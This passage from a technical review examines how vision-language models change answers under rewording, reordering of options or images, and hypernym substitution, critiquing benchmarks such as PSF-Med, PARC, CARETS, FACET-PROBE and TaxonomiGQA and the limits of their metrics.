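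Results are less stable for medical images. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), rewording the question changed between 3% and 38% of models' answers about breast density and between 5% and 22% of their answers about BI-RADS category, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. InternVL changed 37.6% of its density answers, but its accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. Across the models, most changes were from one wrong answer to another. A model that can't read a mammogram has no sound basis for an answer, so small differences in wording may determine which wrong option it picks. Improving how such a model handles language would make its answers more consistent without making them more useful.

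Text around the question can matter as much as the question itself. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the sentence that introduced their questions about tissue slides, SlideChat, the most stable of their four systems, changed a quarter of its answers. Giving Qwen3-VL a one-line persona shifted its accuracy, which paraphrasing the questions had not done for any of the systems.

A test that uses only light rewording can also understate the problem. Lee compared simple changes to captions, such as adding "a photo of", with deeper ones that used synonyms or the passive voice. On average, the deeper changes shifted the scores of EVA02-CLIP, an image-text encoder, more than twice as much as the simple ones did. For two OpenCLIP encoders, the average shift was nearly 50% larger. The SigLIP encoders showed no such increase, and their scores mostly moved a lot under both kinds of change.

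### PSF-Med: rewording questions about chest X-rays

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) give the example of a model that answers "No" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Yes" to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. Their X-rays come from a hospital in Boston (the MIMIC-CXR dataset) and one in Spain (PadChest).

Results differ between versions of the test. The current version has 26,850 questions and 92,856 paraphrases. A language model judged whether each candidate paraphrase kept the meaning, and it rejected 93.3% of those that used negation patterns. Flip rates range from about 3% to 37%. A version from February 2026 has 19,748 questions and about 92,000 paraphrases. A program filtered them by comparing the questions' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and removing pairs with obviously opposite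 wording. Flip rates for its six medical models ranged from 8% to 58%. The current version's stricter filter may explain part of the difference, but the questions also changed.

Both ranges are any-flip rates. Results for MedGemma-4B in the February version show how much depends on what is counted:

- It flipped on 15.6% of the Boston questions and 42.4% of the Spanish ones.
- It changed its answer on only 4.8% of individual Boston question-paraphrase pairs.
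- Its any-flip rate in Boston was 12.4% for questions with three paraphrases and 18.2% for those with five.

*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, by the same researchers, reports a rate of 74% on another selection of 861 Spanish questions. In the current version of PSF-Med, the general-purpose models were tested on only the 500 hardest questions, so their flip rates can't be ranked against those of the medical models.

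Flip rates depended heavily on the kind of rewording. In the February version, MedGemma-4B flipped on 7.2% of synonym replacements, 12.1% of changes in syntax, 18.7% of shifts between formal and casual language and 28.4% of "negation-adjacent" changes. This last group includes changes of framing without any negation, such as asking about signs of a finding instead of the finding itself. These percentages are probably shares of questions rather than pairs, since all exceed the 4.8% of pairs that flipped overall. The other five models showed the same pattern, with framing changes flipping 25% to 35% of answers and synonyms 6% to 8%.

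### Are the framing pairs equivalent?

Sadanandan and Behzadan described the framing changes in the February version as preserving meaning, but the later judge's verdict casts doubt on this. If the February set contained many paraphrases like the ones the judge rejected, some of its flips were correct changes of answer. The embedding filter could not have caught these paraphrases reliably, because average similarity was almost the same for pairs that flipped (0.966, out of a maximum of 1) and pairs that didn't (0.969).

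Replacing a term with a synonym can also change a question's correct answer. The published examples pair "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", and "atelectasis", in which part of a lung loses its air, with "lung collapse". Doctors use "collapsed lung" for both conditions, but an X-ray can show atelectasis without a pneumothorax. In that case, the correct answer to "Is there a collapsed lung?" is yes, and the correct answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" is no.

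However, some flips are contradictory even when the paraphrase is loose. MedGemma-4B answered "yes" to "Can you see cardiomegaly?" and "no" to "Is there evidence of an enlarged cardiac silhouette?" A visibly enlarged heart is evidence of an enlarged outline, so these answers conflict even if a "yes" to the second question wouldn't imply a "yes" to the first. If the model applied a looser standard to "evidence", its answer should have changed from "no" to "yes". Sadanandan and Behzadan instead report that formal questions about "evidence" tend to get more cautious answers.

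In *Predictive Entropy*, a version of MedGemma fine-tuned, or trained further, to answer paraphrases consistently flipped on 114 of the 861 Spanish questions. Excluding rewrites that reversed the question, such as changing "Is X present?" to "Can you rule out X?", removed only ten of the 114. This suggests that mismatched pairs were a minor cause of flips, but only for this model, because its training may have taught it to give the same answer even when the reversed question required a different one. The count also relies on rules to classify the rewrites. Clinicians audited a sample of the paraphrases, but individually reviewed a rewrite for only 28 of the 861 questions.

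Most of the remaining flips were on questions where the model was nearly undecided. In 82% of random pairs of one question that flipped and one that didn't, the model was less certain about the one that flipped, judging by its probabilities for "yes" and "no" on the original wording.

### Consistency with a blank image

A model can be consistent because it makes little use of the image. To check for this, Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays with blank images and, in a separate test, with X-rays of other patients. The table shows their results for three models on questions about whether a finding is present in the Boston X-rays.

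| | MedGemma-27B | MedGemma-4B | CheXagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flip rate with the real X-ray | 9.4% | 18.2% | 28.1% |
| Same answer with a blank image | 85.0% | 66.4% | 71.2% |
| Different answer with another patient's X-ray | 19.6% | 30.8% | 26.4% |
| Any-flip rate with a blank image | 15.2% | 44.3% | 29.3% |

MedGemma-27B flipped about half as often as the 4B model, but it kept its answer more often when the X-ray was removed. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that some of its consistency may come from language priors, and they describe a tension between consistency and use of the image. The evidence for a general trade-off is weak, because CheXagent flipped more than MedGemma-4B and also depended less on the image by both measures. The main results in the paper's current version use a different set of questions, and there the 27B model flips more than the 4B model.

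A model that uses the image can still have a high rate of agreement with the blank image. Suppose 85% of the correct answers are "no", and a model reads every X-ray perfectly but answers "no" when given a blank image. Its answers with the real and blank images will match 85% of the time. MedGemma-27B was the most accurate of the three models, at 74.8% on questions with verified answers, compared with 71.2% for the 4B model. But as Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge, accuracy doesn't show how much either model uses the image, because a model can often be right by relying on how common each finding is.

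MedGemma-4B flipped more than twice as often with a blank image as with an X-ray, so the X-ray made its answers less sensitive to wording. CheXagent flipped about as often either way, so the X-ray did little to reduce this sensitivity.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also looked at attention, the weights that control how much each part of the input contributes to the model's calculations. They used 200 Spanish X-rays on which radiologists had drawn a box around the finding. The areas with the most attention covered 8.4% of the box when the answer flipped and 14.2% when it didn't. This fits the idea that models change their answers when they miss the relevant evidence, although attention weights are an unreliable guide to what a model uses.

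### A feature that affects the answer

Sadanandan and Behzadan used a sparse autoencoder to find out what changes inside MedGemma-4B when it flips. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the model's internal activity at one layer, a long list of numbers, as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Theirs had 16,384 features, with about 77 active at a time. Researchers use such features because they often correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a writing style.

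They collected 158 clear flips and compared the features for each original question and its paraphrase. Feature 3818 was among those that changed most. The more it changed, the more the model's margin between "yes" and "no" tended to move (correlation 0.71).

To test whether the feature caused the flips, they removed the feature's change from the model's activity while the model processed the paraphrase. This restored 44.8% of the lost margin on average and fully reversed 23 of the 158 flips. In 43 cases it restored less than a quarter of the lost margin. The same procedure on 158 pairs that had not flipped moved the margin by only 0.03 on average. So the feature influences the answer, but removing its change did not undo most of the flips.

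The feature's meaning is less clear. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan interpret it as a response to formal language, because its activity was 280 to 386 for phrasings such as "Is there evidence of X?" and at most 50 for casual ones such as "Does this show X?" In a follow-up on the same model, they measured 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and zero for the more formal "Can you exclude pneumothorax?" They concluded that the feature distinguishes questions about whether something is present from questions about ruling it out.

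Neither interpretation explains their main example. The feature's activity was zero for "Is there pleural effusion?" and 268 for "Is pleural fluid present?", although both questions ask about presence and neither is especially casual. The follow-up tested only four questions of each type on a single X-ray, and its authors call it a case study. The fine-tuning results are another reason not to give this one feature too much weight. Although it is in layer 17 of 34, fine-tuning layers 0 to 10 stabilised the margin more than fine-tuning layers 15 to 19.

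### Two fixes that need no training

Sadanandan and Behzadan also set Feature 3818 to zero for every question. On the Boston X-rays, MedGemma-4B's any-flip rate fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, and its accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Agreement with the blank-image answers fell from 66.4% to 63.1%, so the model didn't become more consistent by ignoring the X-ray. Turning off a comparable feature unrelated to flips had almost no effect. Zeroing Feature 3818 reduced flips most for framing changes (by 38%) and least for synonyms (by 19%). On the Spanish X-rays, the any-flip rate fell from 42.4% to 33.8%.

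A simpler fix works on any model. A program identifies the finding named in the question and rewrites the question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" This reduced the Boston flip rate to 12.4% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. A perfect program would turn every paraphrase into the same question and leave almost no flips, so most of the remaining flips must come from questions that the program couldn't convert or converted in different ways. It covered 14 findings and left 12% of questions unchanged. Using both fixes reduced the flip rate to 9.2%, with an accuracy of 76.1%.

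### Rewording compared with changes that alter the answer

The blank-image control shows whether a model uses the picture. Testing whether it also uses the words requires directional tests. In *PARC*, Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 vision-language models both rewordings and edits that change the correct answer. In most of their questions, the model must compare two pictures and answer "Left" or "Right".

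The self-consistency scores are adjusted for guessing, because random answers agree more often when there are fewer options. If *s* is the raw score and *r* is the score expected from random answers, the calibrated score is (*s* − *r*) / (1 − *r*) when *s* is at least *r*, and (*s* − *r*) / *r* when *s* is lower. A perfect model scores 1, a model that guesses scores 0, and a model that always does the opposite of what it should scores −1. The table gives averages over all models and over the datasets that allowed each change.

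| Change | Example, from "Which animal has longer fur?" | Correct answers | Calibrated self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | State which animal has longer fur. | Same | 0.78 |
| Shorter | Which fur is longer? | Same | 0.73 |
| Wordier | In the presented picture, which animal has longer fur? | Same | 0.63 |
| Negation | Which animal has not longer fur? | Different | 0.35 |
| "More" and "less" swapped | Which animal has less long fur? | Different | 0.24 |
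| Antonym | Which animal has shorter fur? | Different | 0.09 |

The models were much better at keeping an answer than at changing it. Awkward English can't be the main reason, because the antonym edits scored lowest and they can produce natural questions such as "Which animal has shorter fur?"

On NYU-Depth V2, a dataset of indoor photographs, the calibrated scores were 0.49 for wordier questions and −0.34 for antonyms. With two options, this means that the models kept their answer in about 75% of the wordier pairs, as they should have, but also in about 67% of the antonym pairs, where they should have changed it. Their consistency under rewording on this dataset is therefore little evidence that they understood the question. The models were also weak on this dataset, and a model that favoured "Left" regardless of the question would produce a similar pattern. On MIT-States, where they were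 more accurate, they kept their answer in 86% of the wordier pairs and changed it in 74% of the antonym pairs.

Schmalfuss and colleagues found no trade-off between consistency and a score that combines accuracy with confidence. InternVL2-40B did best on both, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. This differs from the tension that Sadanandan and Behzadan describe, partly because the two groups measure consistency differently. The averages used to compare models in *PARC* include edits that change the correct answer, so a model can't improve its score by ignoring the question, as it could with a flip rate based only on paraphrases.

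## Changing the order of arguments and answer choices

An order test rearranges the items in a question and leaves the image unchanged. The correct answer stays the same when the items are joined by "and" or "or", as in "a cat and a dog", or when they form a list of choices. With most verbs, however, swapping the subject and object changes the meaning, as in "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog".

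A relation is symmetric if it always holds in both directions. If a cup is next to a plate, the plate is next to the cup, so a tester can swap the nouns in "Is the cup next to the plate?" without changing the answer. An asymmetric relation never holds in both directions. If the cup is on the plate, the plate isn't on the cup, so swapping the nouns turns a "yes" into a "no" and makes a directional pair. If the original answer is "no", the answer after the swap could be either, because the cup may be beside the plate or underneath it. "Chases" is neither symmetric nor asymmetric, because a chase can be one-way, but two animals running round a tree may be chasing each other. For verbs like this, the tester has to check the image to find the correct answer after a swap.

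### Swapping the relation as well

A tester can also swap the nouns and replace the relation with its converse, so that "the car is to the left of the truck" becomes "the truck is to the right of the car". This preserves the meaning only if both versions use the same point of view, because "left" and "right" can refer to the viewer's sides or to an object's own. If two vehicles are parked side by side and face opposite ways, for example, each can be on the other's right.

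In *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) tested converses with TableTest, a set of computer-generated pictures of objects on a table. They paired 64 objects, such as a blender and a cupcake, in every left-right arrangement, which gave 4,032 two-object pictures. The models were InstructBLIP, Idefics2 and Llama 3.2, with 7 to 11 billion parameters. Each model could name at least 96% of the objects when they were shown one at a time, so poor object recognition can't explain most of the errors.

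In one task, the models judged whether a statement such as "the blender is to the left of the cupcake" was true. Each picture came with four statements: a true one, a false one, and the converse of each. Idefics2 was right 95% of the time, Llama 3.2 86% and InstructBLIP 50%. InstructBLIP accepted about three quarters of both the true and the false statements.

In another task, the models had to complete "The blender is to the ___ of the cupcake" or the same sentence with the objects swapped. The swap changes the correct word, so this is a directional change. InstructBLIP was right 92% of the time when the left-hand object came first, but only 12% when the right-hand object did. It seems to have written "left" almost regardless of the picture. Idefics2 did better when the right-hand object came first (93%, against 76% for the other order), while Llama 3.2 did equally well with both orders.

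All three models scored at least 93% on this task when a written description replaced the picture, so they could usually choose the right word once they had the objects' positions in writing. Khemlani and colleagues caution that this was an easy exercise, because the descriptions stated which side of the table each object was on. The models are also small and now old, so their scores provide little evidence about current ones.

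### Two ways to read "or"

"Is there a cat or a dog?" can ask whether the picture contains at least one of the two, so that the answer is "yes" or "no". It can also ask which of them is there, so that the answer is "a cat" or "a dog". Linguists call the first a polar question and the second an alternative question. Speakers usually distinguish them by intonation, which a written question lacks.

Even people who design tests can confuse yes/no questions with questions that offer a choice. Khemlani and colleagues call "Is the A to the left of or to the right of the B?" a yes/no question, although their analysis treats it as a choice between left and right. If it were a yes/no question, the correct answer would be "yes" for every picture in their set.

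Swapping the cat and the dog doesn't change the correct answer under either reading. But a model might answer "yes" to one order and "a dog" to the other, and the test would record an inconsistency even though both answers could be right. A tester can prevent this by adding "Answer yes or no" to the question.

*CARETS* uses "or" in both yes/no questions and questions that ask for a choice. Some of its yes/no templates begin "Do you see either", which makes the intended reading fairly clear, but "Is there a cat or a dog in the image?" can also be read as a choice between the two. Some of its choice questions can likewise be read as yes/no questions, such as "Do you think the black vehicle is a van or a truck?"

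### Results from CARETS

The order test in *CARETS* swaps the two objects in "and" and "or" questions and rearranges the options in choice questions. LXMERT was the most consistent of the six systems on this test, with a self-consistency of 71.0%, compared with 98.8% for people. The other five scored between 58.6% and 66.2%. All six scored lower here than on the rephrasing test, where LXMERT scored 83.8%.

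LXMERT's accuracy was 63.3% and its comprehensive accuracy 51.0%. These scores imply that it gave the same wrong answer to both orders in 20% of pairs, one right and one wrong answer in about 25%, and two different wrong answers in about 4%.

Some of the gap between the two tests comes from the mix of questions. About 65% of the order pairs are choice questions, compared with 48% of the rephrasing pairs, and LXMERT was less consistent on choice questions. The mix alone would have lowered its self-consistency on the order pairs by about 3 points, but the actual gap was nearly 13 points.

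The table shows LXMERT's results by question type, averaged over the order and rephrasing tests. *CARETS* doesn't break them down for the order test alone.

| Question type | Accuracy | Self-consistency | Comprehensive accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 74.5% | 89.3% | 69.8% | 82.8% |
| Two choices | 62.4% | 70.8% | 49.9% | 83.4% |
| Three choices | 55.4% | 68.4% | 44.5% | 83.9% |

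Random guessing would score 50% on both yes/no and two-choice questions, so the gap between those rows reflects a real difference in how well LXMERT handled them. The drop from two choices to three is less informative, because a model that guessed among the listed options would fall from 50% to 33%, much more than LXMERT's 7 points.

LXMERT also did worse on "or" questions than on "and" questions. The paper's table gives 78% for "and" and 56% for "or", while its text gives 81% and 62%. This report uses the table's figures, which the caption describes as comprehensive accuracy.

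The text may report ordinary accuracy instead. That would fit the weakest system's scores of 39% and 35% in the same table, since even random guessing on yes/no questions should give an ordinary accuracy of about 50%.

The other five systems scored at most 4 points lower on "or" than on "and", so the large gap is specific to LXMERT. All six answered "yes" to more than half of the "or" questions, and ViLBERT to 79% of them, although *CARETS* balances the correct answers between "yes" and "no". This bias toward "yes" raises their self-consistency on this test.

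LXMERT answered something other than "yes" or "no" to 9% of the "or" questions, but always answered "yes" or "no" to the "and" questions. It may have treated some "or" questions as a choice between two objects. This can't explain the whole 19-point gap in the text, because even if all of those answers named the right object, counting them as correct would raise its ordinary accuracy by at most 9 points.

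### FACET-PROBE and newer models

Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 models in May 2026 with a suite called FACET-PROBE. It draws on 12 datasets and reorders five kinds of material:

- the answer options in a multiple-choice question
- passages of text that contain evidence
- documents in a ranked list of search results
- the images in a set
- a mixed sequence of text and images

The table shows the any-flip rate across six orders for eight of the models, and the average for all 18. When the answer options are reordered, a flip is counted only if the model chooses an option with different content, regardless of its letter.

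| Model | Options | Passages | Documents | Images | Text and images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11% | 13% | 8% | 10% | 25% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 24% | 11% | 13% | 26% | 17% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9% | 23% | 26% | 15% | 24% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27% | 34% | 29% | 26% | 38% | 31% |
| MedGemma 27B | 43% | 46% | 25% | 19% | 51% | 37% |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 40% | 42% | 19% | 26% | 61% | 38% |
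| Kimi-VL | 45% | 46% | 28% | 18% | 59% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79% | 72% | 41% | 35% | 84% | 62% |
| All 18 models | 36% | 41% | 26% | 24% | 50% | 35% |

Gemini-Pro 3.1 had the lowest average flip rate, 13.4%. More capable models generally flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between estimated ability and average flip rate. This is partly expected, because accurate models have fewer errors to be inconsistent about. The ability estimates also come from the same answers as the flip counts.

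Only the last two kinds of reordering involve pictures. The options column appears to rest on two text-only datasets, one of general knowledge and reasoning questions and one of common-sense questions. Paruchuri and colleagues separately report results for a third dataset, MathVision, which consists of maths problems with pictures. Reordering its options flipped 29% of items for Gemini-Pro 3.1 and 35% for Gemini-Flash 3. In comparable runs on the general knowledge and reasoning questions, reordering flipped only about 10% of items for Gemini-Pro 3.1. The pictures may explain the difference, but the maths problems may also be harder.

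Reordering images is valid only if the question doesn't depend on their positions. The correct answer to "What is in the second image?" changes when a different image comes second. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore removed items whose question or options mentioned an image's position. This removed 52 of 70 items from Mantis-Eval, a general dataset, but only 5 of 200 from MedFrameQA, a medical one. Without this screening, many correct changes of answer would have counted as flips. The screening can still miss items where the order matters but the wording doesn't mention it, such as a comparison of scans taken before and after treatment.

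The remaining items are mostly medical, so the images column is weak evidence about everyday photographs. Low flip rates in this column are also hard to interpret, because a model that made little use of the images would also be stable when they were reordered. FACET-PROBE has no blank-image control to rule this out. Kimi-VL, for example, flipped on 45% of items when the options were reordered but on only 18% when the images were, close to the 15% for ChatGPT 5.5.

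### How many flips come from the new order?

To estimate the effect of order, Paruchuri and colleagues subtract the noise floor, which they measured at temperature 0 only for the two Gemini models. The table compares the noise floor with the results for six different orders on two medical datasets.

| | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | Gemini-Flash 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Images, same order six times | 3% | 10% |
| Images, six different orders | 10% | 14% |
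| Text passages, same order six times | 11% | 15% |
| Text passages, six different orders | 20% | 21% |

Reordering the images therefore added about 7 percentage points for Gemini-Pro 3.1 and 4 for Gemini-Flash 3. With only 195 image items, the 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. For the general knowledge and reasoning questions, reordering the options accounted for between half and three quarters of the flips. At temperatures of 0.7 or more, the noise floor came close to the reordering rate.

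The other 16 models had no control at temperature 0. The researchers repeated the same order for the open models only at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, whereas in the main test those models always chose the most probable token. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models don't let users set the temperature to 0, so random sampling may have affected their answers. In a separate check with three repeated calls per input, ChatGPT 5.5 gave inconsistent answers 28.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 6.3% of the time. Their average flip rates in the main test were similar, at 19% and 17%, but changing the order may have caused a larger share of Claude's flips.

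The 13.4% for Gemini-Pro 3.1 is likewise not the share of items on which order changed its answer, because some of those answers would have flipped without reordering, and testing more orders could reveal flips on other items.

Paruchuri and colleagues also tried to reduce order sensitivity by prompting the Gemini models to rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering. On the medical text passages, this reduced Gemini-Pro 3.1's flip rate from 30% to 18%, but Gemini-Flash 3's rose from 26% to 30%. Neither model's flip rate changed on the maths problems with pictures. A text summary can put written evidence into a fixed order, but it may not help a model that has misread a diagram.

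The position of the image relative to the text can also affect a model's answer. *Where the Image Sits* (2026) tests this with Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026. The test moves only the image, keeping the answer options in the same order, and counts how often the model's decision changes.

### Position preference

Order sensitivity may come from position preference, a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 two-choice questions correctly in either order and always picks the first option on the other 30. Swapping the options changes its answers to all 30. If it picked at random on those questions, about 15 answers would change. Its accuracy would be about 85% in both cases, as long as the correct option came first in half of those 30.

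A tester can detect position preference by placing the correct option in each position in turn and comparing the accuracies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) did this for text-only reward models, which score the answers of other models. A model based on DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option, while all the others favoured the first. A test that always puts the correct answer first would therefore overstate the accuracy of some models and understate that of others.

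Vision-language models also differ in how they respond to reordering, even within one family. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) reversed the two options in a visual jigsaw task. Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 70.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B but fell from 80.7% to 76.0% for Qwen3-VL-4B. For Molmo 2, it fell from 58.7% to 54.0% in the 8B version and barely changed in the 4B version.

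Results also varied when the order stayed the same, so these shifts are not clear evidence of position preference. In the original run, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 36 more of the 150 jigsaw questions correctly than a 30B model from the same family. When Saxena and colleagues repeated the test on different hardware with the options in the same order, the lead shrank to 25. They chose these tasks because smaller models had done unusually well on them, so the results may not be typical.

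Larger models and models that reason before answering may have weaker position preferences. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found pronounced preferences in text models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, but almost none in "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning first. A model that favours no particular position can still change its answer when the order changes, so this finding is consistent with the flips in FACET-PROBE, where the Gemini models also reasoned before answering.

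In TableTest, when the question offered "to the left of or to the right of", the three models averaged 88% to 89% accuracy if the correct relation came first and 66% to 70% if it came second. Khemlani and colleagues suspected that the models were favouring the first relation, so they added an irrelevant one, "inside of", at the beginning or end of the list. Accuracy differed by only about 3 points between the two positions, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which was higher. The models may still favour the first option when both options are plausible, but this follow-up can't show whether they do.

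Some errors that look like position preference come from the wording of the answer choices. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, tested nine open models on simple scenes, such as a sphere beside a cube, with the options in every possible order. They found 55 combinations of model, scene type and options in which the model always chose correctly between two relations, such as "left" and "right", but usually failed when a third, such as "behind", was added. In 97.7% of the errors, the model chose the added word.

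Adding an unrelated word such as "violin" lowered the share of scenes that the models got right in every order by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 97.8 points for the spatial words. The models tended to choose the new spatial word wherever it appeared. A model that chooses "behind" in all six orders gets a perfect score on an order test even though all its answers are wrong. Ma and colleagues picked these combinations because they were extreme, so the results show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

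Paruchuri and colleagues used three language models to classify the causes of 225 flips. The models attributed 18% to the position of an item and 59% to faulty reasoning about its content. These shares are rough because the models often classified the same flip differently and were given summaries of the answers instead of the full questions.

### Shuffling options compared with rewording

*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* compares the effects of rewording the question and shuffling the answer options on the same images. On one set of mammograms, rewording changed 3% to 38% of answers, depending on the model and task, while shuffling changed 40% to 99%. On a second set, rewording changed 5% to 20% and shuffling changed 48% to 92%. The researchers conclude that the models are much more sensitive to the structure of the options than to the wording of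 the question.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of order, because the shuffled lists also contained new options such as "Not Assessable" and "Not Applicable". Qwen2-VL changed 99% of its BI-RADS answers, and it switched to an option of this kind on 56% of all items. It had already chosen "None of the above" for 63% of the original questions, so many of its changes may have replaced one way of declining to answer with another.

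The rewording was also light. It replaced specialist terms with general ones, such as "mammogram" with "image", and did not change the answer options. A fairer comparison would shuffle the original options without adding any and use several kinds of rewording.

Shuffling reduced MedGemma-4B's accuracy on BI-RADS categories from 42.5% to 17.7%, but raised InternVL3-8B's from 7.7% to 21.0%. New answer options probably don't fully explain these changes. Position preference could produce both, since about 59% of the mammograms belong to a single category. A model that favours one position will score well when that category is in that position and badly when it isn't. Rewording changed each model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

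Most of the changed answers were wrong both before and after the shuffle, and the same was true for rewording. None of the four models did better on BI-RADS categories than a program that always gave the most common answer, so many of their guesses may have depended on the layout of the list.

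## Replacing a word with a more general one

Replacing "jacket" with its hypernym "clothes" changes a question's meaning but can preserve its answer, because a picture that shows a green jacket also shows green clothes. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an entailment between sentences. For example, "This is a field sparrow" entails "This is a bird". The entailment runs only one way, so the answer to one question determines the answer to the other in only two of four cases, when the answer to the specific question is yes or the answer to the general question is no.

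| Change | Correct answer to the first question | Correct answer to the second |
|---|---|---|
| "jacket" to "clothes" | Yes | Yes |
| "jacket" to "clothes" | No | Yes or no |
| "clothes" to "jacket" | Yes | Yes or no |
| "clothes" to "jacket" | No | No |

### When the rule fails

The table holds for questions that ask whether something is present, but other words in the question can reverse the rule or make it fail. Logicians call a position in a sentence upward monotone if a true sentence stays true when the word there is replaced with a more general one, and downward monotone if it stays true when the word is replaced with a more specific one.

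- Negation reverses the rule. A picture with no clothes has no jackets, but a picture with no jackets may be full of shirts.
- "Every" reverses it for the noun that follows. Every dog in a picture may be asleep while a cat is awake, so "Is every dog asleep?" and "Is every animal asleep?" can have different answers. The rest of the sentence behaves normally: if every child is wearing a jacket, every child is wearing clothes.
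- "Only" can break it. If only the boy is wearing a jacket, the girl beside him may still be wearing clothes.
- Exact counts break it too. A picture with exactly two dogs may contain five animals. "At least two" causes no trouble.
- Some adjectives depend on the noun. A small elephant is small for an elephant, but it isn't a small animal. A green jacket, on the other hand, is green by the same standard as any other clothing.

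*CARETS* avoids most of these problems because its hypernym questions are only about whether an object is present. However, the object can have an attribute, as in "jogging woman" and "jogging person", and the paper doesn't mention removing adjectives of size, so the test may include a few pairs of the "small elephant" kind.

### The hypernym test in CARETS

The test has 13,952 pairs of questions, divided about equally between the two cases where the answer to the first question determines the answer to the second. In the "yes" pairs, the original question names a specific object that is in the picture, and the changed question uses a more general word. In the "no" pairs, the original question names a general category that is absent from the picture, and the changed question names something within that category. Both words come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in chains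 from specific to general.

| System | Self-consistency, "yes" pairs | Self-consistency, "no" pairs | Contradictory answers, all pairs | Different but compatible answers, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 80% | 87% | 12% | 5% |
| BAN | 75% | 79% | 13% | 10% |
| ViLBERT | 69% | 84% | 18% | 5% |
| VisualBERT | 68% | 80% | 19% | 7% |
| MMBT | 61% | 80% | 23% | 7% |
| CNN+LSTM | 75% | 72% | 10% | 17% |

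Five of the six systems were more consistent on the "no" pairs. *CARETS* interprets this as a weakness with hypernyms: a system that detects a steak may still answer "no" when asked whether there is any meat. The paper concludes that models need a more structured, hierarchical grasp of concepts.

The first two columns can't support that conclusion by themselves, because they actually compare questions whose answer is "yes" with questions whose answer is "no". The correct answer is "yes" for every pair that moves from a specific word to a general one, and "no" for every pair that moves the other way. The direction is also only a label, because the systems answered each question separately, with no memory of the other one.

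A bias towards answering "no" would produce the same gap. Suppose a model correctly answers 75% of the questions whose answer is "yes" and 90% of those whose answer is "no", regardless of how general the noun is. If its errors are independent, its self-consistency will be 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% on the "yes" pairs and 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% on the "no" pairs, close to MMBT's scores of 61% and 80%.

Counting contradictions gives a better test than measuring self-consistency. A model contradicts itself if it reports a jacket but no clothes, but not if it reports clothes but no jacket, though it may be wrong about one of them. Self-consistency treats both cases as failures. Because of the way *CARETS* orders its questions, a contradiction occurs exactly when the answer to the original question is right and the answer to the changed question is wrong, so the published scores are enough to calculate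 the last two columns of the table. For MMBT, 81.84% of the original answers were right and 58.97% of pairs had both answers right, so 22.87% of pairs contained a contradiction.

If a model's only fault were a uniform bias towards "no", it would give contradictory answers as often as different but compatible ones, because the bias would affect "jacket" and "clothes" equally. Contradictory answers outnumbered compatible ones by more than three to one for MMBT, and by at least two to one for ViLBERT, VisualBERT and LXMERT. These models answered "no" too often for general words, "yes" too often for specific ones, or both. The bias towards "no" may explain the gap that the paper reports, but it doesn't explain the contradictions.

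Missing concepts are only one possible cause of inconsistent answers, and unfamiliar wording is another. People usually call a steak a steak, so a system trained on people's labels for objects may have seen few questions about "meat". Extra training on questions from the same templates raised LXMERT's self-consistency to 94%, the same as people's. That training may have made the wording familiar, but it could also have taught LXMERT the categories.

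Some of WordNet's categories are odd as well. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) extracted chains for 1,216 nouns and discarded 315, many because the chain was too abstract or because WordNet had classified the noun badly, such as listing "bubble" as a kind of "ball". Jimenez and colleagues revised the WordNet entries by hand for *CARETS*, and people's high consistency suggests that few unreasonable pairs remained.

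### TaxonomiGQA

Developers build most vision-language models by adding an image encoder to a language model trained only on text, then training the result further. Qin and colleagues tested whether training on images changes a language model's knowledge of categories. They compared seven vision-language models with the language models they were built from, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Qwen2.5-7B.

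A language model can't process a photograph, so TaxonomiGQA uses only text. A program turns a GQA scene graph into a description, with sentences such as "There is a dog on a yellow surfing board". The model reads the description and answers a yes/no question about it. The program then replaces the object in the question with each of its hypernyms. A question about dogs becomes a question about canines, then mammals, vertebrates and animals.

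TaxonomiGQA excludes any question whose hypernyms also cover another object in the scene, so if the answer to the specific question is "no", the answer to the general one is also "no". For example, if the only animal in the description is a brown dog, the answers to "Is there a white dog?" and "Is there a white animal?" are both "no". TaxonomiGQA can therefore replace specific words with general ones whether the answer is "yes" or "no", which the *CARETS* test can't do.

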